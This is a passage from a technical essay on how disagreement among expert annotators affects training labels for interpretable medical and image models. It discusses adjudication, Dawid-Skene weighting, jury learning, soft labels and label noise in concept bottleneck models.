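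Adjudication corrects oversights better than counting votes does, because people look again. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists grade photographs for diabetic eye disease, first alone and then in discussion until they agreed. The majority of their independent grades missed 11.9% of the cases that they classed as moderate or worse after discussion. When the team compared a separate panel of ophthalmologists with the agreed grades, the most common causes of error were missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) at 36% and image artifacts at 20%. A grader who missed a microaneurysm will usually concede when a colleague points it out.

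Some of the specialists' disagreements were about definitions. A few had counted fatty deposits up to two disc diameters from the centre of the retina as a reason for referral, but the standard protocol sets the limit at one, and the group went back to that. Where the official grades were ambiguous, the specialists agreed on sharper boundaries. They said afterwards that they had been more precise than doctors are in everyday practice. A clinician who later corrects a model trained on such labels may therefore use a looser definition than the model learned.

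Many teams have a senior expert settle disagreements instead of discussing them. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) had two consultants label 650 chest X-rays and a senior radiologist decide where they disagreed. For atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), agreement between the consultants was low, with a kappa of only 0.15. The team then tested how well automatic rules reproduced the senior radiologist's decisions. Marking atelectasis present if either consultant saw it gave a kappa of about 0.90, while requiring both to see it gave 0.21.

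So the arbiter nearly always sided with whichever consultant had seen something. This is sensible if the other consultant overlooked a faint sign. But if the consultants had different thresholds, the looser definition was applied almost every time without anyone choosing it. The labels alone can't show which happened. The senior radiologist attributed many disputes to missing clinical history, which doctors normally use to tell one cause of a shadow from another. For those cases, the better remedy is to supply the history.

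An arbiter may also add little to a majority vote. In *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification*, a senior expert gave the final label for 115 cases after seeing three colleagues' labels. The colleagues split two to one in 45 of those cases, and the senior expert sided with the majority every time. The majority might have been right in each case, or the senior expert might have deferred to it.

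Adjudicators disagree with one another too. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, collected passages from chatbots' medical answers, mostly ones where earlier reviewers had disagreed about whether there was a factual error. Pairs of medical experts adjudicated 114 of these. Both experts found an error in 90, both found none in 2, and they split on 22. Raw agreement was 81%, but Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance agreement, was 0.05. A low alpha was likely because errors were so common in this pool. Even so, agreement on "no error", calculated as in the previous section, was only 4/26, or 0.15, so one expert's finding of no error was weak evidence that another would find none. Cecil and Freedman advise against treating either expert's judgement as the final truth.

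### Weighting readers by reliability

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to give better raters more influence without knowing the true labels. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) describes the procedure, which starts with a guess at the true labels, usually the majority vote. The procedure then counts how often each rater departs from that guess, uses these error rates to re-estimate the labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

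For a yes-or-no concept, each rater j has two numbers, which *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) writes as αⱼ and βⱼ. The sensitivity αⱼ is the share of true cases that the rater accepts, and the specificity βⱼ is the share of non-cases that the rater rejects. If raters err independently, the odds that the concept is present are

odds = prior odds × ∏(yes) αⱼ/(1 − βⱼ) × ∏(no) (1 − αⱼ)/βⱼ

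Two accurate readers can rightly outweigh three who often miss spikes. If the prior odds that the nodule has spikes are even, and all five readers have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, each yes multiplies the odds by 4 and each no divides them by 4. Two yeses and three noes then give odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% probability. If instead the two who said yes score 0.9 on both measures, and the three who said no are just as specific but catch only half of true cases, the odds become 9² × (5/9)³, about 14 to 1, or a 93% probability.

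A problem arises when equally careful readers define spiculation differently. Suppose five readers label 100 nodules, and all five accept 20 and reject 60. The other 20 have a few short spikes, so two readers with a broad definition say yes and three with a strict one say no. If the majority vote is taken as the truth, there are 20 yeses and 80 noes. Measured against that, the strict readers are perfect, and the broad readers have a specificity of 60/80, or 0.75. The recalculated truth equals the first guess, so the procedure stops.

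If a third broad reader replaces one strict reader, the method's estimate of the truth becomes 40 yeses. It now scores the broad readers as perfect and gives the strict ones a sensitivity of 0.5, though nobody became more or less careful. The method treats a difference of definition as error and assigns that error to the smaller camp. Its assumption of independent errors fails here because readers who share a definition disagree with the others on the same cases. The labels of a competent minority then count for less, even on cases where the definition wasn't in question.

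The method also handles properties that come in degrees poorly. *AGORA* (2026), which concerns panels of AI judges, points out that Dawid and Skene assumed a fixed set of classes, so their model is wrong when the underlying quality is continuous. On the Cambridge X-rays, the method agreed with the senior radiologist on atelectasis at a kappa of only 0.23. But with two readers, the method had no majority to start from, so this result is weak evidence about larger panels.

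### Eleven intensive-care consultants

In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) trained a separate model on the labels of each of 11 intensive care consultants at a Glasgow hospital. Each consultant graded the same 60 hourly patient records from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). The records listed the patient's adrenaline and noradrenaline doses, the oxygen in the air they were breathing, and their blood oxygen level, blood pressure and heart rate. Although the consultants all had the same information, their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.383.

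The team trained a separate random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on each consultant's grades. It then ran the 11 models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern. Half came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive and half from the last hour before a patient died there. Cohen's kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. Across all 11, Fleiss' kappa was 0.174 for the patients who left alive and 0.267 for those who died. The consultants had given few E grades, so the figure for deaths is based on little training data.

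Sixty cases is a small training set, and two models trained on one consultant's labels for different patients would also have disagreed somewhat, though the study did not test this. But lasting differences in judgement clearly played a part. Consultant 2 gave the middle grade C to 3.3% of the records, and consultant 8 gave it to 36.7%. Both consultants were consistent enough for a model to predict their grades well, yet their two models agreed at only 0.27 on the Bern records.

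Sylolypavan and colleagues then compared two ways of forming a consensus. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants scored 0.254 on the Bern records. This score (micro-averaged F1) amounts to the share of records classified correctly, where A was the right answer for patients who left alive and E for those who died. For the second consensus, they measured how "learnable" each consultant's grades were by training on part of them and predicting the rest. Learnability ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. A model trained on the majority vote of only the consultants above 0.7 scored 0.438 on the Bern records, better than nearly all the single-consultant models.

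The improvement is large, but removing inconsistent graders may not explain all of it. Any answer of B, C or D counted as wrong, which favours models trained on consultants who used the extreme grades freely. Consultants 2, 4 and 8 had highly learnable grades, and the models of consultants 2 and 4 also recognised the most discharges. In a further test with five hours of readings per patient and more lenient cut-offs, the restricted consensus did only slightly better than the full one.

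Learnability is also an imperfect measure of quality. A consultant who graded every patient C would be perfectly learnable, while one who weighed the six values in a complicated but sound way might fail the test. Screening is useful when some panel members apply their own rules erratically, but it gives no basis for choosing between consultants 2 and 8, who both pass. A wrong choice between them harms patients, because some leave too early under a lenient definition of "stable", and a strict one keeps a bed from the next person who needs it.

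### Whether expertise settles the matter

When labelers disagree because their skill differs, as when a trainee misses a microaneurysm, the right rule is to ask the most experienced person instead of taking a vote. One expert's labels also cost less, are more likely to follow a single definition, and come from someone who can explain them.

Sylolypavan and colleagues doubted that intensive care has a "super expert" of this kind, but their evidence is weak. The data were anonymous, so they didn't know who was senior. Instead they checked whether the models that best predicted their own consultant's grades also did best in Bern, and found a correlation of 0.51. But how consistently a consultant grades doesn't show how senior they are, and with only 11 models, a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.85 would fit that result.

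Experience evidently doesn't bring people to the same definition. The three retina specialists had all completed fellowships, yet they began with different rules for referral, and each alone caught only 74% to 82% of the moderate-or-worse cases that the three later agreed on. The six veteran dermatologists in the previous section also agreed poorly on hard images.

Often nothing outside the expert's judgment can check it, either. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI for finding inflammation around the roots of teeth, examined what 44 studies had used as the truth. In 34 of them, it was either a clinician's reading of the same image given to the model or unclear. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covers eye imaging, found that 29 of 167 test datasets relied on a single grader. Most gave the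 graders' profession, but few described their experience well.

Expertise is therefore a better guide to what is in the image than to what the word should cover. An expert can have good grounds for a definition, for instance that it predicts biopsy results better than a rival does, but then the evidence for the definition is the biopsy results rather than the expert's seniority. When the senior expert's definition is poor, or just unusual, it causes problems for colleagues who correct the model later, because they enter "not spiculated" according to their own definition and the model applies the senior expert's.

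### Writing the definition down

The rules so far leave the definition unwritten. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that whoever creates a dataset should decide openly what its labels are for. *Descriptive* annotation asks raters for their own views and keeps their disagreements. *Prescriptive* annotation asks raters to set their views aside and apply one written definition. A researcher studying how people perceive hate speech needs descriptive labels, and a company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues think most datasets fall between the two, so their labels neither represent a range of views nor reflect one consistently.

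They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts, with 60 raters randomly assigned to three groups of 20.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria, with full guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Giving raters a short definition worked no better than asking for their personal opinions. The two groups without full guidelines also tended to disagree about the same posts, which suggests that raters with only a short definition relied on their own. A developer who gives raters just a concept's name and a one-sentence explanation will probably get the same result.

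A kappa of 0.78 shows that people can apply the guidelines consistently, but it is no evidence that the guidelines define the concept correctly. Suppose the nodule has two spikes on an otherwise smooth edge. It is spiculated under a guideline that requires "at least one spike" but not under one that requires "spikes around most of the edge", and annotators could reach excellent agreement with either.

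Written guidelines work well when people disagree because the instructions are vague. They also make the chosen definition public, so people can see what they are objecting to. But somebody has to write and maintain them. Röttger and colleagues mention 300 pages of leaked rules for Facebook's moderators, and note that raters fill any remaining gaps with personal judgement. A bad guideline harms people whose views the drafters never sought or whose cases they never imagined.

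Datasets usually don't record which guideline clause led to each label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording the guidelines the rater applied to each item. A team that later amended the clause on single spikes could then find the affected nodules without relabelling the whole dataset.

### Concepts that stay contested

No guideline will end the argument over what some concepts mean. In 1956 the philosopher Walter Bryce Gallie called these "essentially contested concepts", and held that using them properly involves endless dispute about how they should be used. Art and democracy are standard examples. Such a concept expresses a value judgement and has several parts, which people can weigh differently. Its use can also change with circumstances, and each side knows that others reject its version.

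"Toxic" fits this description well. Calling a comment toxic condemns it, and people disagree about how much weight to give the speaker's intention, the wording, the target and the harm. A platform can publish a rule and train raters to follow it, but someone who thinks the rule excuses harassment won't accept it as the definition of toxicity.

"Spiculated" is a contested concept in the sense used here, but radiologists could end the dispute by adopting a convention, such as requiring three spikes, without giving up any convictions. For some other clinical concepts, a convention could settle only part of the dispute. Whether a cancer treatment counts as "supported", for example, depends partly on how much uncertainty a doctor thinks a patient should accept.

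People may also call a concept essentially contested to excuse badly written instructions. Gallie himself did not think that every use of such a concept is as good as any other, since one side can have better arguments. A developer can justify a definition of spiculation by showing that it is useful for diagnosis, but justifying a definition of toxicity also requires some account of who had a say in it.

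### Whether averaging is neutral

Averaging appears to avoid taking sides. The soft label of 0.4 reflects the two readers who said yes, whereas a majority vote would discard their answers. This is sensible for an unclear image, because a firm label would overstate what anyone knows.

Averaging the readers' votes is much less neutral when their definitions differ. The result depends on whom the developer recruited, and replacing one strict reader with a broad one would change the label from 0.4 to 0.6. Five readers are also too few to represent a profession. Even if they were a random sample, two yeses out of five would be compatible with anything from about 5% to 85% of all radiologists saying yes. And once the system has to act, someone applies a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 turns the 0.4 into a no, which is the majority's answer again.

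A vote share also discards how sure each person was. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) imagine a panel in which everyone is 51% sure of one label and 49% sure of another. Everyone votes for the first, so the soft label gives it 100%. They propose asking each rater for probabilities and averaging those instead. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, models trained on probabilities from about six raters per image did about as well as models trained on vote shares from 51, though each judgement took longer.

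Stated probabilities help with unclear cases, but their average doesn't show whether experts were unsure or defined the concept differently. Two radiologists average 50% if each says 50% because the image is blurred, or if they see it perfectly but say 0% and 100% because their definitions differ. An overseer can tell these cases apart only if the developer has kept the individual labels.

Averaging is neutral in the narrow sense that it gives every recruited rater the same weight. Equal weighting is still a choice about whose definition governs, and it seems neutral mainly because nobody had to state it.

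### Separate concepts and the user's choice

If groups of readers consistently use different definitions, the developer can make each definition a separate concept. The nodule is then labeled "no" for strict spiculation and "yes" for broad spiculation, and both labels are correct. A radiologist can correct the value for the definition they use, and the model treats the correction as applying to that definition.

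Giving each school of experts its own concept needs more evidence than the other rules. The developer has to establish that the schools exist, which takes many cases labelled by the same people, and then has fewer labels for each concept. If there are no stable schools, as may be the case in breast pathology, splitting the concept gives the overseer a longer list of concepts, some of them meaningless.

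Another option is to let the user decide. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a method that offers an expert several sets of concepts to choose from. It generates many candidate bottleneck models, discards those below a set accuracy, and builds a short list by repeatedly adding the candidate least like those already chosen. If the expert keeps one concept from a set, the method can look for others that work well with it.

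In a test on artificial data that seven different combinations of concepts could explain, the best versions of the method found six of the seven with 20 proposals, while other ways of choosing the short list found one. On hospital measurements such as heart rate and temperature, the method used no concept labels and recovered four of five concepts the team had defined in advance.

On the artificial data, all seven combinations led to accurate predictions, so accuracy couldn't identify the right one. Someone had to choose a set of concepts on other grounds. Brown and colleagues did not test the method with real experts, so we don't know whether clinicians would choose consistently or choose the same set.

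Letting users choose the definition makes sense when they disagree because their purposes differ. A screening clinic may want the broad sense of spiculation to avoid missing cancers, while a surgeon deciding whether to operate may want the strict one. But a patient's result can then depend on who is on duty. Users can also pick the definition that gives the answer they already favour, so the system should at least record which definition was used.

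### Naming the jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) keeps the single verdict but requires the developer to state who decides it. The system learns to predict how each rater would label a new case. The developer then specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men, and the system draws matching raters from the dataset.

The online toxicity dataset contains 107,620 comments, each with five ratings on a scale from 0 to 4, from a pool of 17,280 people. The model predicts a rating by combining representations of the comment, the individual rater, and the groups the rater belongs to. To reach a verdict, it draws 100 juries that fit the specification, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of those averages. A comment counts as toxic if the median is 1 or more.

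The same arithmetic works for the nodule. The strict readers' ratings average 1.33 and the broad readers' 4.5. A jury of six strict and six broad readers averages 2.92, just under the cut of 3, so the answer is no. Replacing one strict reader with a broad one raises the average to 3.18, and the answer becomes yes. Gordon and colleagues call this a counterfactual jury, meaning one that reverses the verdict with the smallest change in membership. If changing one juror out of twelve changes the label, the developer knows that the case depends on the definition.

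Predicting individual raters' responses reduced the model's errors and narrowed the gap in accuracy between Asian and Black raters. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction per comment, missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. Its error was 0.83 for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters, so a prediction meant to represent everyone was further from some groups' views than from others'. With jury learning, those errors fell to 0.62 and 0.65. A version given only raters' groups had an overall error of 0.81, compared with 0.61 for the full model, so people also differed a good deal within groups.

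Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of the results. The share of non-white people on these juries was 2.9 times their share among the dataset's raters. On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. Raters had disagreed more about the reversed comments (46.4% of pairs) than about the rest (37.2%), so the choice of jury mattered most for contested comments, as it should. The experiment shows that explicit choices change outcomes, but whether the new outcomes are better depends on the jury and can't be determined from an accuracy score.

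Jury learning suits concepts that remain contested after the instructions are clear and labelling mistakes are corrected. But a developer can pick a prejudiced jury, and the jurors' votes are model predictions, made without deliberation. A platform could also use the jury to avoid blame for a decision. Gordon and colleagues want organisations to publish the composition of their juries and to remain responsible for the results.

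They tested the method only on toxicity, but suggest applying it to medical decisions in future work, for example with a jury that shares a patient's priorities about quality of life. For a concept like spiculation, the useful facts about a juror would be where they trained and which definition they follow, but medical datasets rarely include these. The eye-imaging review found that even the graders' level of experience was poorly described, so most developers could not yet assemble such a jury from the labels they have.

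## Training a concept layer on disputed labels

A developer who can't assemble a jury still has to train the concept layer on the available labels, including conflicting ones. Conflicting labels can damage both parts of a bottleneck model. The concept predictor g gets contradictory targets for similar cases, and the function f, which computes the answer from the concepts, learns each concept's weight from values that may be wrong.

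### What random errors do

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured this damage on CUB, a bird dataset with 112 yes-or-no concepts and 200 species. They flipped each concept label in the training set with a fixed probability. They trained g and f separately, so f learned directly from the flipped labels. The last column gives the accuracy after they replaced every predicted concept with its original label.

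| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy with every concept corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Concept accuracy falls much less than species accuracy, but at 85.4% the model still gets about 16 concepts wrong per photograph instead of 4, and the errors tend to be in the concepts that most affect the species prediction. Park and colleagues call a concept "susceptible" if it loses more accuracy than the average concept, and about 23% of concepts were susceptible. At 40% noise, the model was right 39.6% of the time on susceptible concepts and 98.6% on the others. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most weight in the prediction were susceptible.

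Rare features may be especially vulnerable to flipped labels. Suppose 10% of photographs show an orange tail. After 40% of the labels flip, 6% of photographs have a correct "present" label and 36% have a false one, so six out of seven "present" labels are wrong.

The last column shows the damage to f alone. With 40% noise and every concept value corrected, the model identifies only 53.1% of the birds, because f learned the wrong weights. The model trained on clean labels does better without any corrections, so an expert's later corrections can't undo the damage from bad training labels.

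When g and f were instead trained jointly, species accuracy at 40% noise was 50.1%, but concept accuracy fell to 57.3%. The joint model kept much of its species accuracy by predicting concept values that departed from their labels. This is arguably worse for an overseer, because the answers look reasonable while the concept values are often wrong.

### Remedies for mislabelled concepts

Park and colleagues combine a change to training with a rule for choosing which concepts to correct. The training method, sharpness-aware minimization, shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most increases the training error, computes the update there, and applies it to the original parameters. This favours solutions in which small changes to the parameters have little effect on the training error. Once the model is in use, an expert corrects the concepts whose predicted probabilities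 are closest to 50%. Ideally the expert would correct the susceptible concepts, but finding those requires a second model trained on clean labels, so the method uses uncertainty as a proxy.

At 20% label noise, the new training method raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2%, and correcting the ten most uncertain concepts per photograph then raised it to 85.1%. Correcting ten random concepts instead raised it to only 65.6%. Most of the gain came from the corrections, since the ordinary model reached 82.0% when its ten most uncertain concepts were corrected. The training method also added 4.7 points when the labels were clean, so it seems to improve accuracy generally more than it counteracts noise. At 40% noise, accuracy was only 12.4% with both the training method and the corrections.

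The simulated expert always entered the original label. When a concept is disputed, the model may be uncertain about exactly the cases where real experts would enter different values.

*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the loss function instead. It adapts Direct Preference Optimization, a method for training language models on pairs of better and worse answers. The new loss assumes only that each concept label is better than the model's own guess, whereas ordinary training assumes the label is correct. At each step, the model samples a guess from its current probabilities for the concept. If the guess differs from the recorded label, training raises the label's probability. Otherwise, nothing changes.

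If the model gives the recorded label probability p, ordinary training pushes towards that label with strength 1 − p. The preference loss applies this push only when the drawn label differs from the recorded one, which happens with probability 1 − p, so its average strength is (1 − p)². At p = 0.5, the average push is 0.25 with the preference loss and 0.5 with ordinary training.

Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels distort the average update less. However, correct labels also have less effect, and the protection is weakest where it would be most useful, when the model already doubts a wrong label. If the model gives a wrong label a probability of only 10%, the label's effect on the update falls only from 0.90 to 0.81.

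The experimental results are more persuasive than the proof. The CUB annotators had rated their certainty from 1 to 4, and Penaloza and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels with the highest rating, 20% of those with the next highest, and so on up to 40% of those with the lowest. With this added noise, an ordinary joint model reached 73.3% species accuracy, compared with 75.3% without it. A joint model with the preference loss reached 79.3%, compared with 80.0%. With the preference loss, corrections also remained effective until noise reached about 40%.

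The loss doesn't settle a dispute about definitions, though. Suppose experts say "yes" to 80% of a group of similar cases. Ordinary training settles at a prediction of 0.8. The preference loss settles where the two pushes balance:

0.8(1 − p)² = 0.2p²

Here p is the predicted probability of "yes", and the solution is p = 0.67. The prediction is less extreme but still on the majority's side, and an overseer can no longer read it as the share of experts who would say "yes".

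### Random flips and real disagreement

Randomly flipping 40% of the labels is an extreme test. If half the cases have a concept and two readers each mislabel it at random with probability γ, their expected kappa is (1 − 2γ)². Noise of 10% then corresponds to a kappa of 0.64, 20% to 0.36, and 40% to 0.04. The Madrid dermatologists' kappas of 0.35 to 0.55 on most of the features listed earlier would correspond to noise of roughly 13% to 20%. At those levels, Park and colleagues' separately trained model loses about a fifth to a third of its accuracy but doesn't collapse.

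A more important difference is where the errors fall. Imagine a large collection of nodules in which 60% are smooth, 20% are clearly spiculated and 20% have a few short spikes. A strict radiologist labels a random half and a broad radiologist labels the rest. By the strict definition, 10% of all the labels are wrong, as with 10% random flips, but these errors are all on nodules with a few short spikes. Random flips affect every kind of nodule equally, so with enough cases the model can still learn the right answer for each kind, because 90% of its labels are correct.

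The errors from the broad definition are all on the nodules with short spikes, half of which are now labeled "yes". Collecting more cases doesn't change that proportion. The model will do well on the clear nodules and predict about 0.5 on the disputed ones. Its overall accuracy may look better than it would under random noise, but the cases someone is likely to correct will remain unresolved.

Park and colleagues also tested structured noise. They flipped labels within groups of related concepts, such as wing colours, and in another test they flipped neighbouring concepts together. Species accuracy fell in much the same way, and concept accuracy fell slightly more at high noise. These patterns are closer to real mistakes, but they don't include a rater who consistently applies a different rule.

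Another of their experiments comes closer. They asked ChatGPT which of the CUB concepts each species has. Its answers matched the human labels only 21.8% of the time, yet a bottleneck model trained on them reached 68.5% species accuracy, 5.8 points below the original. This is probably because ChatGPT gave each species one fixed description, and f can recognise a species from a consistent description even if it is wrong. So a model can learn a very different definition of its concepts and lose little accuracy, and a developer who checks only the final answers might not notice.

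### What the "clean" labels record

The labels that Park and colleagues treated as clean are open to dispute. They are majority votes for each species, and Saralajew and colleagues compared them with what the annotators had recorded for each photograph. The labels matched the annotators' records on about 82% of photograph–concept pairs. Keeping only the pairs where the annotator was fully certain discarded almost half the data but raised agreement only to 84%, so annotators' uncertainty explains little of the disagreement.

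Some conflicts arise because the feature is out of view, and some because the single annotator made a mistake, such as describing a bird's tail when only its head is visible. The vote itself causes many others. In about 64% of the conflicts, the annotator saw a feature that is marked absent in the species label. This can happen when only one sex has a particular plumage and most photographs show the other.

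A model that followed the visible evidence would therefore match the species labels only about 82% of the time. A model can reach concept accuracies of 95% or more only by inferring features from the species. Saralajew and colleagues checked this with a model that computes each concept from a small patch of the photograph. When they trained it on species labels, the patch with the highest score lay near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model was mostly using the head to predict body concepts. When they trained it on labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

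If someone looks at the wing and corrects "wing colour" in the first model, they overwrite a number that mostly reflects the head. The medical equivalent would be to record a spiculated margin for every tumour of a type that usually has one. Labels recorded this way would be consistent but would no longer describe the scan.

When Saralajew and colleagues switched from species-level concept labels to labels for individual photographs, a joint bottleneck model's species accuracy fell from 72.6% to 58.2%. This drop is a more realistic estimate of the harm from inconsistent labels than randomly flipping labels gives, but it also reflects the loss of a shortcut, because species-level labels give every photograph of a species the same concept values. When they gave a classifier only the annotators' labels for each photograph, the best accuracy was 37.5%, so the annotators' concepts evidently don't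 contain enough information to name most of the birds.

### Identical concepts, different diagnoses

Concepts that carry too little information can look much like concepts with conflicting labels. In *Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro (2026) studied Derm7pt, a public set of 1,011 skin lesion images. Each image has a diagnosis and labels for seven criteria from a melanoma checklist, such as streaks, dots and globules, and a blue-whitish veil. They grouped images with the same seven labels and called each combination of labels a profile.

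Of the 305 profiles, 50 contained both melanomas and other lesions. One of these had four images, all with irregular streaks, irregular globules and a blue-whitish veil, and two of the four were melanomas. The 50 profiles covered 306 images, or 30.3% of the set, including 136 of the 252 melanomas.

A model that receives only the seven labels must give every image in a profile the same diagnosis, so it does best by picking the more common diagnosis in each profile. That gets all 705 images in the consistent profiles right and 226 of the other 306, so its accuracy can't exceed 931/1,011, or 92.1%. This limit applies only to models that pass definite concept values to f, because a model that passes probabilities can distinguish a lesion with a 0.55 probability of irregular globules from one with a 0.95 probability.

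Conflicting profiles can occur even when every concept is labelled correctly. Two lesions can have the same seven features and still be different diseases because the checklist omits what distinguishes them, which might be how fast the lesion grew or something visible only under a microscope. The developer would then need to add a concept, since relabelling wouldn't resolve the conflict.

Other conflicts probably come from labelling. Nápoles and colleagues describe a melanoma and a harmless growth with the same profile, in which hairpin-shaped blood vessels are the only feature present. When they looked at the images again, they thought the melanoma's vessels were irregular and its pigment diffuse, which would separate the two, but they want dermatologists to confirm this. Independent experts could relabel the conflicting images to show which explanation applies. If the experts agree that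 both images should have the same labels, the list of concepts is probably too short, but if they disagree about the labels, the definition or the image needs attention.

Counting conflicts is a rough measure of label quality for other reasons too. The collection has only about three images per profile, and a profile with a single image can't contain a conflict, so a larger collection might reveal more. Careless labelling can also hide conflicts by giving different profiles to lesions that look the same. Even a concept with randomly assigned values would split some of the 50 profiles and raise the 92.1% limit. A developer who adds a concept should therefore test it on new cases before concluding that it helps.

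Nápoles and colleagues recommend training only on consistent data. Removing all 306 conflicting images leaves no conflicts but loses more than half of the melanomas. Removing only the 170 that aren't melanomas keeps every melanoma and in effect teaches the model to call all 50 profiles melanoma. That may suit a screening clinic, where a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm.

Both options discard ambiguous cases that an overseer would probably want to examine. Nápoles and colleagues also filtered their test images, so their best model's 90% accuracy after the full removal was measured on lesions without conflicts. None of the 19 network designs they tried predicted the concepts themselves with more than 70% accuracy.

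### Three pathologists per image

A developer can keep disputed cases and train the model on the experts' disagreement. *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, 2025) did this on a large scale, with 1,015 images of small tissue samples and 54 pathologists from ten countries, who had a median of 15 years' experience. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by how far its glands have lost their normal structure, from Gleason pattern 3 (still recognisable as glands) to pattern 5 (hardly any glands left).

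Three pathologists independently outlined areas in each image and chose an explanation for the grade from a fixed list. The list has three levels. Each Gleason pattern has several explanations, such as "poorly formed glands" for pattern 4 or "single cells" for pattern 5, and most explanations have finer sub-explanations. Agreement fell at each step down:

| Level of detail | Fleiss' kappa in different groups | Pixels where at least two of three agreed | Pixels where all three agreed |
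|---|---|---|---|
| Gleason pattern | 0.23 to 1.00 | 97.5% | 61.3% |
| Explanation | −0.05 to 0.86 | 86.4% | 45.4% |
| Sub-explanation | −0.22 to 0.85 | 67.8% | 30.0% |

Each image the pathologists annotated already had its relevant areas marked and a grade that one to six earlier pathologists had settled on. The annotators could choose explanations from a different pattern if they disagreed, but the grade probably made them agree more on the pattern than they would have otherwise. This could account for part of the drop in agreement from patterns to explanations. It can't as easily account for the further drop to sub-explanations, because nobody had shown the annotators an answer at either level. Some decline is also inevitable, since two people who choose different sub-explanations of the same explanation still agree on the explanation.

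Agreement also varied between explanations. Mean kappa was 0.61 for "individual glands" and 0.50 for "poorly formed glands", but overall kappa was only 0.18 for "compressed glands" and 0.15 for "single cells". For the four most disputed explanations, 88% to 95% of the labeled pixels had a label from only one of the three pathologists.

Mittmann and colleagues judged the sub-explanations too inconsistent, so they trained their main model on the explanations. For each pixel, the model predicts a probability for every explanation, then adds up the probabilities that belong to each Gleason pattern. Because the researchers fixed this last step in advance, noisy labels can't corrupt it as they corrupted f in the bird experiments.

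The study compared majority votes with soft labels, which use the share of pathologists who chose each explanation. Suppose three pathologists label a pixel "poorly formed glands", "glomeruloid glands" and "individual glands". A majority vote has no winner, so training has to skip the pixel. But the first two explanations belong to pattern 4 and the last to pattern 3. Soft labels give each explanation one third, so pattern 4 gets two thirds, which preserves the two pathologists' agreement on the pattern.

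Mittmann and colleagues trained models on explanations with the standard cross-entropy loss, then used the Dice score to evaluate them on Gleason patterns, counting each pattern equally. The Dice score is twice the overlap between the predicted and reference areas, divided by the sum of the two areas, so a perfect match scores 1. Models trained on soft labels scored 0.625, and those trained on majority votes scored 0.168. When the researchers trained models directly on the patterns, where the pathologists mostly agreed, soft labels had no great advantage. One would expect this if soft labels help by preserving information from disputed pixels.

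The final model, trained on explanations with soft labels and a modified loss, had an overall Dice score of 0.713 on the patterns, compared with 0.691 for a model trained directly on the patterns. Each model was trained three times, so the safest conclusion is that predicting the reasons for a grade did not make the grade less accurate. The score overstates the model's accuracy because it excludes pixels without a clear majority label and because the reference patterns come from annotators who had seen a grade first.

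Soft labels did not solve the problem for the rarest explanations. Pathologists use comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside a tumour) to judge a patient's risk, but the final model never ranked it as the most likely explanation for a pixel. The model did assign it some probability, but pathologists usually see a map of only the most likely explanation at each point, so less likely explanations don't appear. Mittmann and colleagues call this a blind spot in research on soft labels.

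### Soft labels or separate annotators

Three votes give only a rough estimate of how a whole profession would vote, and a model can fit that estimate too closely. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) tested training on one vote drawn at random for each pass through the data, instead of on a soft label of 2/3 and 1/3. A label with two of the three votes would then appear in about two thirds of passes. The average update is the same as with soft labels, but individual updates vary more.

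They tested this on small photographs of animals and vehicles with many votes each, and scored how closely the predictions matched the full set of votes (lower is better). With five votes per photograph, soft labels scored 0.586 and random draws 0.560. With all the votes, they scored 0.510 and 0.505, while majority vote scored 0.728. Random draws beat soft labels in every comparison with few votes, but each comparison used only five training runs, and none remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The result may not carry over fully to concept labels, because people don't dispute what counts as a cat or a lorry in the way that experts dispute "single cells".

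Random draws and soft labels both lose track of who said what. Rodrigues and Pereira (2018), in *Deep Learning from Crowds*, kept the annotators separate. Their network first computes one shared set of class probabilities, σ. For each annotator r, it then multiplies σ by a matrix Wʳ to predict the label that this person would give:

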